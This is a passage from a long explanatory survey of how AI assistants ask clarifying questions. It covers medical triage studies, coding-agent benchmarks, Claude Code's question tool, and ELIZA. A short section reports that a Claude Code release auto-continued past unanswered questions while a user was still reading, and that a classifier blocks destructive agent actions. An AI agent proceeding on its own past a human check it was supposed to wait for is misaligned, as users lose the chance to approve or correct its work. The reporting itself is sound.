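The losses were small except in search, and even the search result is uncertain, because the same model scored 57% in longer conversations where the user also revised details and switched tasks. Changing the task lowered accuracy more in math, to 87.5%. So receiving the answers separately now seems to reduce performance only modestly when an assistant asks two or three questions about one task, at least with a model as strong as GPT-5.5.

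### What a cooperative simulated user leaves out

Of the training methods described here, only CollabLLM was tested with real people. DialogGRPO's developers acknowledge that people, unlike its simulated user, give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to explain, and that their preferences may emerge or change during the conversation. The developers describe the reported gains as a likely upper bound. BACE's simulated shopper is even easier to work with, since it always gives the correct value for whatever the model asks about.

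A fully vague query in VagueBench hides about five of the roughly six things the user wants. At DialogGRPO's rate of 0.87 facts per turn, recovering all of them would take five or six questions, and someone looking for a restaurant might give up after two. Changing λ and the other reward settings can make the model ask fewer questions, and the developers recommend adjusting these settings for each application.

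## Medical advice: asking for the missing symptoms

Someone with a severe headache may not know that it matters whether the pain came on suddenly. A doctor knows to ask, but a person who consults a chat assistant has to mention it unprompted unless the assistant asks too. Most of the tests so far used simulated users who had the missing fact ready. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when members of the public decide what to tell the model.

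### 1,298 people and ten scenarios

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options was best: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

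The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

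Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

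These models are now old, so the study can't show that a search engine would still beat a chat assistant. Participants were also acting out an illness they had read about, without the pain or worry that might make a real patient describe it differently.

### Where the relevant condition got lost

Symptoms missing from the conversations explain only part of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5%. Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so the fall can be divided into two parts.

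| Model | Named by the model with the full case | Named by the model in the chat | Named in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

On average, 26 percentage points of the gap arose before the model named a relevant condition, and at least 34 arose afterwards. Missing details can therefore directly account for less than 44% of the gap. The real share is probably smaller, because models also missed conditions for other reasons.

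The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine did not. One person given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it occurred.

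The nine out of 30 and the average loss of 26 points measure different things, though the proportions are close. A model can name a relevant condition from an incomplete description, or miss one despite a complete description. With a sample of only 30, the true share of such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The study doesn't separate symptoms that users volunteered from those they mentioned because a model asked. No group used an assistant instructed to interview the patient, so the study can't show how much asking better questions would have helped.

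Some of the other failures would have been hard to fix by asking questions. In two conversations, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two more, it started with correct suggestions but added wrong ones after the user gave further details. Some users also narrowed the conversation with questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

In two conversations with GPT-4o about the bleeding scenario, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking the second user how the headache started could have corrected the answer. But the symptoms both users mentioned can also point to meningitis, which was on the doctors' list, so GPT-4o already had reason to recommend urgent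 care.

The larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions. Asking about more symptoms might help indirectly by letting the model shorten its list, but the user would still have to understand which suggestion fits best and what to do about it.

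A test with simulated patients would have missed much of this. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the human participants.

### MT-InfoSeek: a diagnosis in three questions

MT-InfoSeek, the project behind the animal-guessing game described earlier, also has a medical test that examines the questions themselves. Huang and colleagues took 59 decision trees from clinical textbooks and guidelines. Each tree starts with a symptom and branches based on the patient's answers and test results until it reaches a diagnosis or recommendation. The researchers hide the last one to four facts on a path, and the model has to ask for them one at a time.

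The model receives the possible recommendations and a list of topics it may ask about, including some from unrelated trees as distractions. It can ask up to ten questions. If a question matches a fact on the path, a second language model supplies that fact. Otherwise, it replies "Not sure". In a manual check of 200 such replies, 7% were clear mistakes. For example, the second model treated a question about the type of hair loss as one about its duration.

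In an example on the Huang and colleagues project page, a 35-year-old has pain somewhere in an arm or hand. The interview goes as follows:

1. The model asks whether the pain is worst in the forearm, elbow, wrist or hand. The patient says it is in the hand, which determines what to ask next. For pain in the forearm, the next question would be about redness.
2. The model asks whether the fingers change color in the cold, a sign of Raynaud's, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. The patient says no.
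3. The model asks whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends or straightens. The patient says yes.
4. The model answers that the most likely diagnosis is trigger finger, in which a tendon catches as the finger moves.

After the second answer, the model has ruled out Raynaud's but has no positive evidence for trigger finger, so a diagnosis then would be a guess. After the third, another question would only delay the diagnosis. A doctor who asked about clicking first might suspect trigger finger immediately, but the test scores questions against the order in the published tree.

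The results below are for cases with ten distracting topics.

| Model | Correct, one fact missing | Correct, four facts missing | Share of the four facts obtained | Questions asked, four facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 77.5% | 83.6% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 65.6% | 78.9% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 62.6% | 81.4% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.6% | 54.6% | 66.5% | 5.1 |
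| Qwen3-30B | 48.6% | 33.9% | 53.6% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 31.7% | 53.2% | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39.0% | 29.5% | 59.5% | 6.5 |

Asking more questions did not by itself make a model more accurate. When four facts were missing, gpt-oss-20B asked more questions than GPT-5 but obtained fewer of the facts and was right less than half as often. When one fact was missing, Qwen3-4B asked an average of 5.3 questions but failed to obtain it in 26% of cases.

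The order in which the model obtained the facts also seemed to matter. GPT-5-mini was right 82.0% of the time when it obtained all three missing facts in the tree's order, and 61.7% of the time when it obtained them in another order. Each figure comes from about 60 cases, and the cases in which it used another order may have been harder.

Much of the difficulty came from a lack of medical knowledge. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini all 59 decision trees, its accuracy with three facts missing rose from 55.7% to 88.4%, eliminating about three-quarters of its errors. The trees used the same wording as the test and set out the procedure explicitly, so ordinary medical reference works would probably help less. But the result suggests that a model willing to ask questions can still fail to ask a useful one because it doesn't know which fact distinguishes the possible conditions.

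### Stopping too early and too late

MT-InfoSeek also reports whether models stopped asking at the right moment, but only for its logic problems, not for the medical cases. The next table divides the logic problems with three missing facts by whether the model stopped as soon as it had enough information, kept asking after that, or finished without enough.

| Model | Stopped on time | Kept asking | Finished without enough |
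|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 81.5% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 8.8% | 81.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.8% | 79.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.5% | 27.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0% | 29.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.2% | 23.3% | 72.5% |

Each model in the table stopped asking questions at the right moment in at most one in seven problems. GPT-5 usually asked too many questions, averaging 4.7 per problem, while the Gemini models usually stopped too soon.

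Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model on the medical cases, but a model's record in one field is a poor guide to when it will stop asking questions in another. In one set of problems about gene regulation, also with three facts missing, GPT-5 kept asking unnecessarily only 7.9% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained enough information in 88.3% of cases.

The researchers also tried rejecting any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions. With this rule, Qwen3-30B obtained enough information in 53.2% of problems, up from 27.5%, but the rule made no significant difference for GPT-5-mini. An assistant talking to a patient couldn't apply this rule directly, because nobody would have told it how many facts were missing.

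The test provides less evidence about whether a model will notice a gap without help, because the instructions for the logic problems stated that the initial facts were insufficient and told the model to ask. Removing that reminder lowered the share of problems in which Qwen3-4B obtained enough information by 14 percentage points but had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini. Models also estimated how many facts were missing from problems that were all incomplete. They wrongly called a problem complete only 0.6% of the time, but a model that always reported a gap would have made no such errors.

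MT-InfoSeek also treats every question as equally burdensome, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Its decision tree for pelvic pain includes how long the pain has lasted, which the patient can answer in a few seconds, but also the result of a pregnancy test and the findings of a laparoscopy (keyhole surgery).

### HealthBench and AMIE's patients

OpenAI's HealthBench tests replies in realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, lists recognizing when more context is needed as one mark of a good reply, along with accuracy, clear communication and telling people when to seek care.

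The criteria carry positive or negative points. Suppose a reply to someone with a headache could earn 8 points for recommending urgent care and 5 for asking whether the pain started suddenly. A reply that recommends urgent care without asking would receive 8 of the 13 points, or 62%. Another model could score higher by explaining the danger signs better, without ever asking about a missing symptom.

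This makes it hard to tell from the overall scores how well a model asks questions. LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional in July 2026. It lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 32.0 in June on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of conversations. Neither figure measures context seeking separately. The scores also can't be reliably compared between companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic score HealthBench Professional differently.

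OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it offers to free users, has become better at asking for relevant context and recognizing when someone may need urgent care. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, so the change could affect many of them. But HealthBench grades the model's next reply. It doesn't test whether a patient can answer the model's question or acts on the eventual advice, which is where performance dropped most in Bean's study.

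AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that asks about a patient's symptoms and medical history by text chat. Google tested it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where 100 adults with urgent care appointments completed a chat. AMIE also presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. Google Research describes the study as its first step beyond synthetic scenarios. One aim was to learn how AMIE could help gather information before a visit.

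This arrangement addresses both losses in Bean's study. The system leads the interview, so patients don't have to guess which symptoms matter, and a clinician then helps them interpret the suggestions. But the AMIE study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE's questions led to better care than a written form or a nurse's questions would have. It also excluded visits related to pregnancy or psychiatric concerns, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025). Because every patient was due to see a clinician, the study is weak evidence about people at home who are deciding whether to seek care.

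### When another question is worth the delay

An assistant that doesn't ask about a symptom may reassure someone who is having an emergency, but asking about everything may delay someone who should be on their way to hospital. The right number of questions depends on how likely an emergency already is.

Let p be the probability that the patient is having an emergency. Suppose, with invented values, that reassuring someone in an emergency does 1,000 units of harm and sending someone to hospital needlessly does 20. One question costs 1 unit of effort, plus 5 units of harm from delay if there really is an emergency. If the question would settle the matter, the expected costs are:

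- Reassure the patient: 1,000p
- Send the patient to hospital: 20(1 − p)
- Ask first: 1 + 5p

Asking is best when p is between about 0.1% and 76%. Below that range, danger is too unlikely to justify even one question. Above it, the assistant should send the patient to hospital immediately. If the assistant needs five questions instead of one, the expected loss from asking rises to 5 + 25p, and the range shrinks to between about 0.5% and 33%. A long interview therefore suits a painful finger much better than a severe headache with a stiff neck, where p is higher.

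In Bean and colleagues' data, missed emergencies seem a more pressing danger than unnecessary hospital visits, because participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious their scenario was. The researchers also considered whether cautious models might send too many people to hospital, but found no significant evidence that people using models rated their cases as more urgent than the control group did.

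The assistant can also avoid part of the trade-off by giving urgent advice before asking questions. It could have told the second headache patient to seek emergency care because of the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, then asked whether the pain had started suddenly. The answer might help identify the cause, but the patient would already know they needed help.

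## Claude Code: when a coding agent stops to ask

People can read a chat assistant's answer and reject it within a minute, but a coding agent's mistakes take longer to notice. Anthropic's Claude Code uses the language model Claude to read a project's files, change them, run commands and test the result. Anthropic tells users that they can watch it work or "step away entirely". If the agent guesses early on how an app should store its data, much of its later code will depend on that guess. If it asks while the user is away, the work may stop until they return.

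Suppose a job takes 40 minutes, the agent's guess about some detail is right 80% of the time, and a wrong guess means starting over. If the user is at their desk, getting the right result takes 48 minutes on average when the agent guesses, and 41 when it asks and they answer in one minute. If they leave for an hour as soon as the job starts, guessing takes 68 minutes on average, because the right result is usually ready when they return. Asking takes 101 minutes, because the job can't proceed until they return and answer. The delay a question causes therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is there to answer it, which the agent may not know.

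### What half a million sessions recorded

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts questions and interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude classified them. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

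Two of the findings are easy to confuse, because both come out at "more than twice":

- On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, gives the figures as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns.
- Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If Cosmic's figure is right, Claude asked in less than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

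Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common reasons for its own stops were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
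| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic takes Claude's asking more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Part of the rise also has a simpler explanation, since a turn on a complex task probably involves more decisions. An agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions would still ask in more of those turns.

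The data don't show whether a question was needed, whether the answer changed the work, or how often Claude should have asked and didn't. The interruptions are some evidence of missed questions, since 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. But another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a question might not have prevented.

Comparing questions with interruptions is also a poor test of who notices problems first, because someone who has walked away can't interrupt. People who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users also let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

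### Multiple-choice questions

Claude Code can ask questions in ordinary text, but it also has a tool for asking them, AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call can present one to four questions with two to four options each. Users may be able to pick several options, and developers can add an "Other" choice for a typed answer. For a new mobile app, Claude might ask which platforms it should run on and whether to build one version for all of them or a separate one for each. For choices about layout or color, it can show a mock-up of each option.

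The tool is the third design Anthropic tried. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that answering questions in plain text seemed to take users too long. The developers first had Claude submit its questions with its plan, but this confused Claude, and the user's answers might have contradicted the plan. They then asked Claude to write questions in a set format that the program could turn into a menu, but Claude sometimes added sentences or left out options. With a separate tool, the program shows the questions in a box and pauses the agent until the user answers.

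Questions are especially common in "plan mode", where Claude reads the code and asks what it needs to know before proposing any changes. Claude sometimes hands parts of a job to helper agents, which can't use the question tool. A helper that finds a gap in its instructions has to make an assumption or return the problem to the main agent. Google's coding agent has a similar tool, which also offers two to four options and pauses until the user answers or dismisses the question, according to Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool*.

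### When the answer arrives late

Plan mode puts questions at the beginning, when there is no work to lose. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps when it comes later. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW* that left out the goal, a constraint such as a threshold, an input such as which data source to use, or background knowledge. In some of these tasks, an agent could succeed without the missing information.

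The researchers first measured how many actions each model took on a task with full instructions. They then ran the task with one fact missing and supplied that fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions, in a message worded as if the user had forgotten to mention it. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps, regardless of an agent's ability to ask for it.

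Gulati and colleagues expected that

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If a quarter of them did, the answer could still be worth up to 75% of its original value. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work.

The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks come from a test called MCP-Atlas, and the code repairs come from SWE-Bench Pro.

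| What was missing | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was nearly as good as having it from the start, but learning it halfway through helped very little. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action.

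Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but their code-repair results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. One likely reason is that code is easy to rewrite, so an agent can undo much of what it did on a wrong assumption.

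But the code-repair figures may make late answers look better than they are. Agents with full instructions finished some of these tasks in a single action, and for those tasks all five answers arrived after the first action. Each group also had only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model. Agents that received a missing input at 10% outscored agents with full instructions, more likely by chance than because waiting helped.

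Late answers also waste work. In code repair, an agent that got its answer 10% of the way through had already taken 0.7 actions that didn't appear in the run with full instructions, compared with 10.4 for an agent that got it at 90%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful about the code.

In a separate experiment, three models each ran 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks from a test called TheAgentCompany, and could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but it didn't ask in almost half the sessions, even though every task was missing something.

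The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. That may be true, but their finding that goals must be clarified early comes from the tool tasks. They observed the models' own questions on the office tasks, where supplying the goal early made no reliable difference. Agents seldom completed those office tasks even with full instructions.

### What an agent can look up for itself

A coding agent can often find what it needs in the project, so asking the user may waste their time, whereas a chat assistant that doesn't know which laptop someone wants can only guess or ask.

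*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real programming problems from GitHub. GPT-4o rewrote each problem report as a summary that left out much of the detail. Agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. In the last condition, the instructions required agents to ask questions, because they seldom did otherwise.

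Asking questions let the agents solve up to 74% more problems than they did with the summary alone. When it asked, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89% as high as it did with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 scored 54% as high. Asking also raised Claude Sonnet 4's average number of steps from 65 to 75. With the summary alone, it explored the code extensively and tried several solutions to make up for the missing details.

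The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent could work out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems for which it obtained these locations and 38% of the others. For Qwen 3 Coder, the figures were 52% and 55%. It often searched for the files even after receiving their locations, so the question wasted a turn. The problems on which a model asked about files may have differed from the rest, but the results suggest that stronger agents should save their questions for things they can't learn from the code, such as what the user wants the program to do.

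Real reports are often vague too, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that they tend to include more error messages and code snippets than the summaries did. The test therefore probably overstates how much a typical user's answers would help.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about details that affect the solution and that the user is likely to know. On incomplete programming problems, the model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because irrelevant answers cluttered the agent's instructions.

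*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests how efficiently agents ask questions. It uses three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one with the goal removed, one with technical requirements removed, and one with a precise term replaced by a loose one such as "clean up". Eleven agents questioned a scripted user about these 2,250 tasks. Their instructions all encouraged questions, so the test measures how well they ask rather than whether they would ask unprompted.

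The main measure of efficiency is the average turn in which an agent gets the missing requirements. An agent that gets two requirements in its first turn and a third in its fourth averages 2. An agent that gets only one of the three, in its first turn, averages 1, which looks better, so the average should be read alongside the share of requirements the agent got.

| Agent | Requirements recovered | Average turn |
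|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 74.8% | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |

GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, such as asking about both the sort order and the type of data. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about the type of data, waited for the answer, and only later asked about the sort order. For someone who checks on an agent every half hour, getting both questions in one message could save half an hour. Claude Code's tool allows up to four questions at once.

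Li, Wu and Chang had GPT-4o write code from vague instructions without asking any questions. It passed the tests 8.9% of the time, compared with 89.0% when it had the missing details. This is a severe measure, because the tests often checked exactly the requirements that had been removed, while a user might accept several other programs.

### Questions nobody is there to answer

On July 1, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that continued without the user if a question went unanswered for 60 seconds, as described in nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*. The company hadn't announced the change. One user complained on Hacker News that the program had accepted an answer while they were still reading the text above the question.

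Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, replied there that it had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He apologized for the way the timer was introduced and said he hadn't meant the tool to be a safety check, but some users had come to rely on it as one. Other users recognized the original problem. One had left Claude with what should have been hours of work and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question. Anthropic soon changed the program to wait by default, and users can now turn on a timer.

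The same choice comes up in other coding agents. According to Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex can put a time limit on a question and may settle it without the user once the time runs out. In June 2026, a user reported on the Cursor forum, in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, that the Cursor agent's questions were timing out, and asked for a way to make it wait indefinitely.

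A timer works well for absent users but can cut off someone who is still thinking. An agent could instead leave the question open and continue with its best guess. In the 40-minute job, this would take about 40 minutes on average if the user is at their desk, since a wrong guess would waste only the first minute's work. If the user is away for an hour, it would take 68 minutes, the same as guessing. In both cases, this is at least as fast as the alternatives, provided the agent can discard the work based on a wrong guess.

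An agent's actions can usually be undone. When Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Before taking an action like that, it is much safer for the agent to wait for the user's answer.

OpenAI has moved in this direction with GPT-6 Astra. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, describes guidance in Codex for asking questions without stopping the conversation for each answer. If the question tool isn't available, as in some automated sessions, the model asks an ordinary question instead. There seem to be no published figures on how often GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models ask questions in practice.

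Anthropic has also reduced interruptions for permission. On most plans, Claude Code no longer asks before each risky action by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A separate program checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive or irreversible. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. This changes how often users have to approve actions, but not necessarily how often Claude asks what they want.

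### Why Claude Code asks more than a chat model

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a question. Most chat models in VagueBench asked for clarification on fewer than 4% of vague queries, while Claude Code stopped for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the hardest tasks. But only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If that share also holds for the hardest tasks, it asked such questions in about 2% of those turns. The two rates still aren't comparable, because every query in that part of VagueBench was vague, while many requests to Claude Code are presumably clear.

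Claude Code also gets more encouragement to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, gives it a tool for asking, and prompts it to use that tool in plan mode. The models Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested seldom asked without such instructions. *LHAW* likewise told its agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they could ask the user. The software around a model can matter as much as the model, as it did in AM-Bench's computer tasks. In ClarEval, Codex and Aider both used GPT-5, but Codex recovered almost twice the share of missing requirements.

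The work also raises questions that neither the user nor the agent could have asked at the start. Someone who wants an app to load faster may not know that the agent could either store results in memory or rewrite a slow database query, and the agent may not find these options until it has read the code and measured where the time goes. Choices between approaches were the most common reason Claude stopped, and a chat model that answers from the request alone is much less likely to discover them.

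## From ELIZA to "ask me": questions in place of statements

Claude Code's questions about competing approaches usually depend on what it has found in the user's code. ELIZA, a 1960s program from MIT, could produce a plausible question from the user's words alone, without any information about what they meant. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes the program's rules, a script of replies and a sample conversation, so anyone can work out by hand how the program would answer a sentence.

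### One sentence, step by step

ELIZA took its replies from a script, which listed keywords and, for each keyword, patterns for taking a sentence apart and building a reply. Weizenbaum kept the script separate from the program, so people could write new ones, including some in Welsh and German. In the sample conversation, the script made ELIZA reply like a psychotherapist. At one point the user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", which the program would handle as follows:

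1. *Keyword.* The program reads from left to right. It reaches the comma without finding a keyword, so it deletes "Well". It then finds "my", which has a rank of 2. If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank determines the reply.
2. *Swap of pronouns.* As it reads, the program changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
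3. *Decomposition.* The first pattern for "my" requires "your" and then a family word, such as "mother". "Boyfriend" isn't on the list of family words, so the pattern fails. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), allows any words before and after "your". It splits the text into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
4. *Reassembly.* The first reply for this pattern is (YOUR 3), which means "your" followed by the third part. ELIZA types "Your boyfriend made you come here".
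5. *Memory.* Because "my" was the highest-ranked keyword, the program also builds a second reply from one of four other patterns, chosen at random, and stores it.

The first reply only repeats the user's words, but ELIZA cycles through the replies for each pattern. The fourth reply for this pattern would have been a question, "Is it important to you that your boyfriend made you come here".

The stored reply appears at the end of the conversation, when the user types only "Bullies", a word that isn't in the script. ELIZA would often respond with a stock phrase such as "Please go on", but depending on a counter, it sometimes uses the oldest reply in its memory. Here it asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come. It could have asked the same question if the user had typed "Tuesday", even though it appears to have connected the boyfriend with bullying.

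*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), which describes the restoration of the original program, reports that the recovered version lacked several features in Weizenbaum's paper, including the list that keeps lower-ranked keywords in reserve.

### Why Weizenbaum chose a therapist

Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which one speaker could appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. A travel agent who said the same thing would seem incompetent. By imitating a therapist, Weizenbaum avoided having to store facts about boats or anything else, because users read intelligence into the program's replies.

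Weizenbaum reported that some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that others wanted to be alone with it. These are anecdotes, and Weizenbaum gave no count of how many people reacted this way. They show that questions can keep people talking and make them feel understood, but not that the conversations helped anyone or that a program making statements would have had less effect.

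Weizenbaum saw a danger in how easily ELIZA gave the impression of understanding. He thought the test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard, and ELIZA discarded almost everything. If a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, a better program would infer that he might be widowed or divorced, while ELIZA would have asked about his family.

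Weizenbaum also wrote that ELIZA had so far been meant to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a program would have to reveal this lack to communicate effectively with people. A good clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the 1982 film or the 2014 one?", shows the user exactly what the assistant doesn't know. "Tell me more about your family" sounds more attentive but gives the user no way to tell whether the program has understood anything. Closing questions that merely prolong a chat have the same problem.

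### The same argument as an explanation and as a question

A counter-question can also contain an argument. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements about socially divisive subjects were logically valid. The study compared no feedback, an AI system's explanation of why a statement did or did not follow, and feedback that phrased the relevant information as a question.

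Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, includes an example that begins with the statement that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI system asks whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed. The system could make the same point by explaining that one failure doesn't prove so general a claim. Unlike ELIZA's questions, this one would make no sense after a different statement.

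People recognized logically flawed statements significantly more often when given the questions than when given explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that the study had 210 participants and that the questions also made people more inclined to check information against other sources.

The advantage Danry and colleagues report for questions is in judging flawed statements, but a tool that made people suspicious of everything would also help them reject more of those. The benefit therefore also depends on how people judge valid statements. If questions lead someone to reject two more flawed statements but also two more valid ones, their overall accuracy hasn't changed.

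The AI system in the experiment was also always correct, so people could do well by rejecting any statement that drew a skeptical-sounding question, without working out what was wrong with it. An assistant that asked equally skeptical questions about sound arguments might lead people to reject those too.

The task also covered only whether a conclusion follows from the reason given, not whether the reason is true. The reason in the example is false, because Parliament passed the Equality Act in 2010 and had not repealed it when the study appeared. The question about "one bill in Britain" exposes the weak reasoning but presupposes that the bill failed, so a participant could answer it correctly and still believe the bill had failed.

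### Later trials, and chatbots that argue with beliefs

A later experiment included an AI system that made mistakes. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. For each question, participants first answered alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion, and finally received one of six kinds of support, such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence in its suggestion, or questions prompting them to reflect on it.

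The suggestion was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 cases. Participants had initially been right in 203 of these, but switched to a wrong answer in 94 of them after seeing the suggestion. They switched before receiving any support, so these were errors that a good question could correct.

The reflective questions did not significantly improve accuracy, while showing the AI's confidence did. Chen and colleagues suspect that the questions required too much thought. On their measure of how much information a user has to process, the questions scored 1.97, the highest of the six, and the confidence levels scored 0.60.

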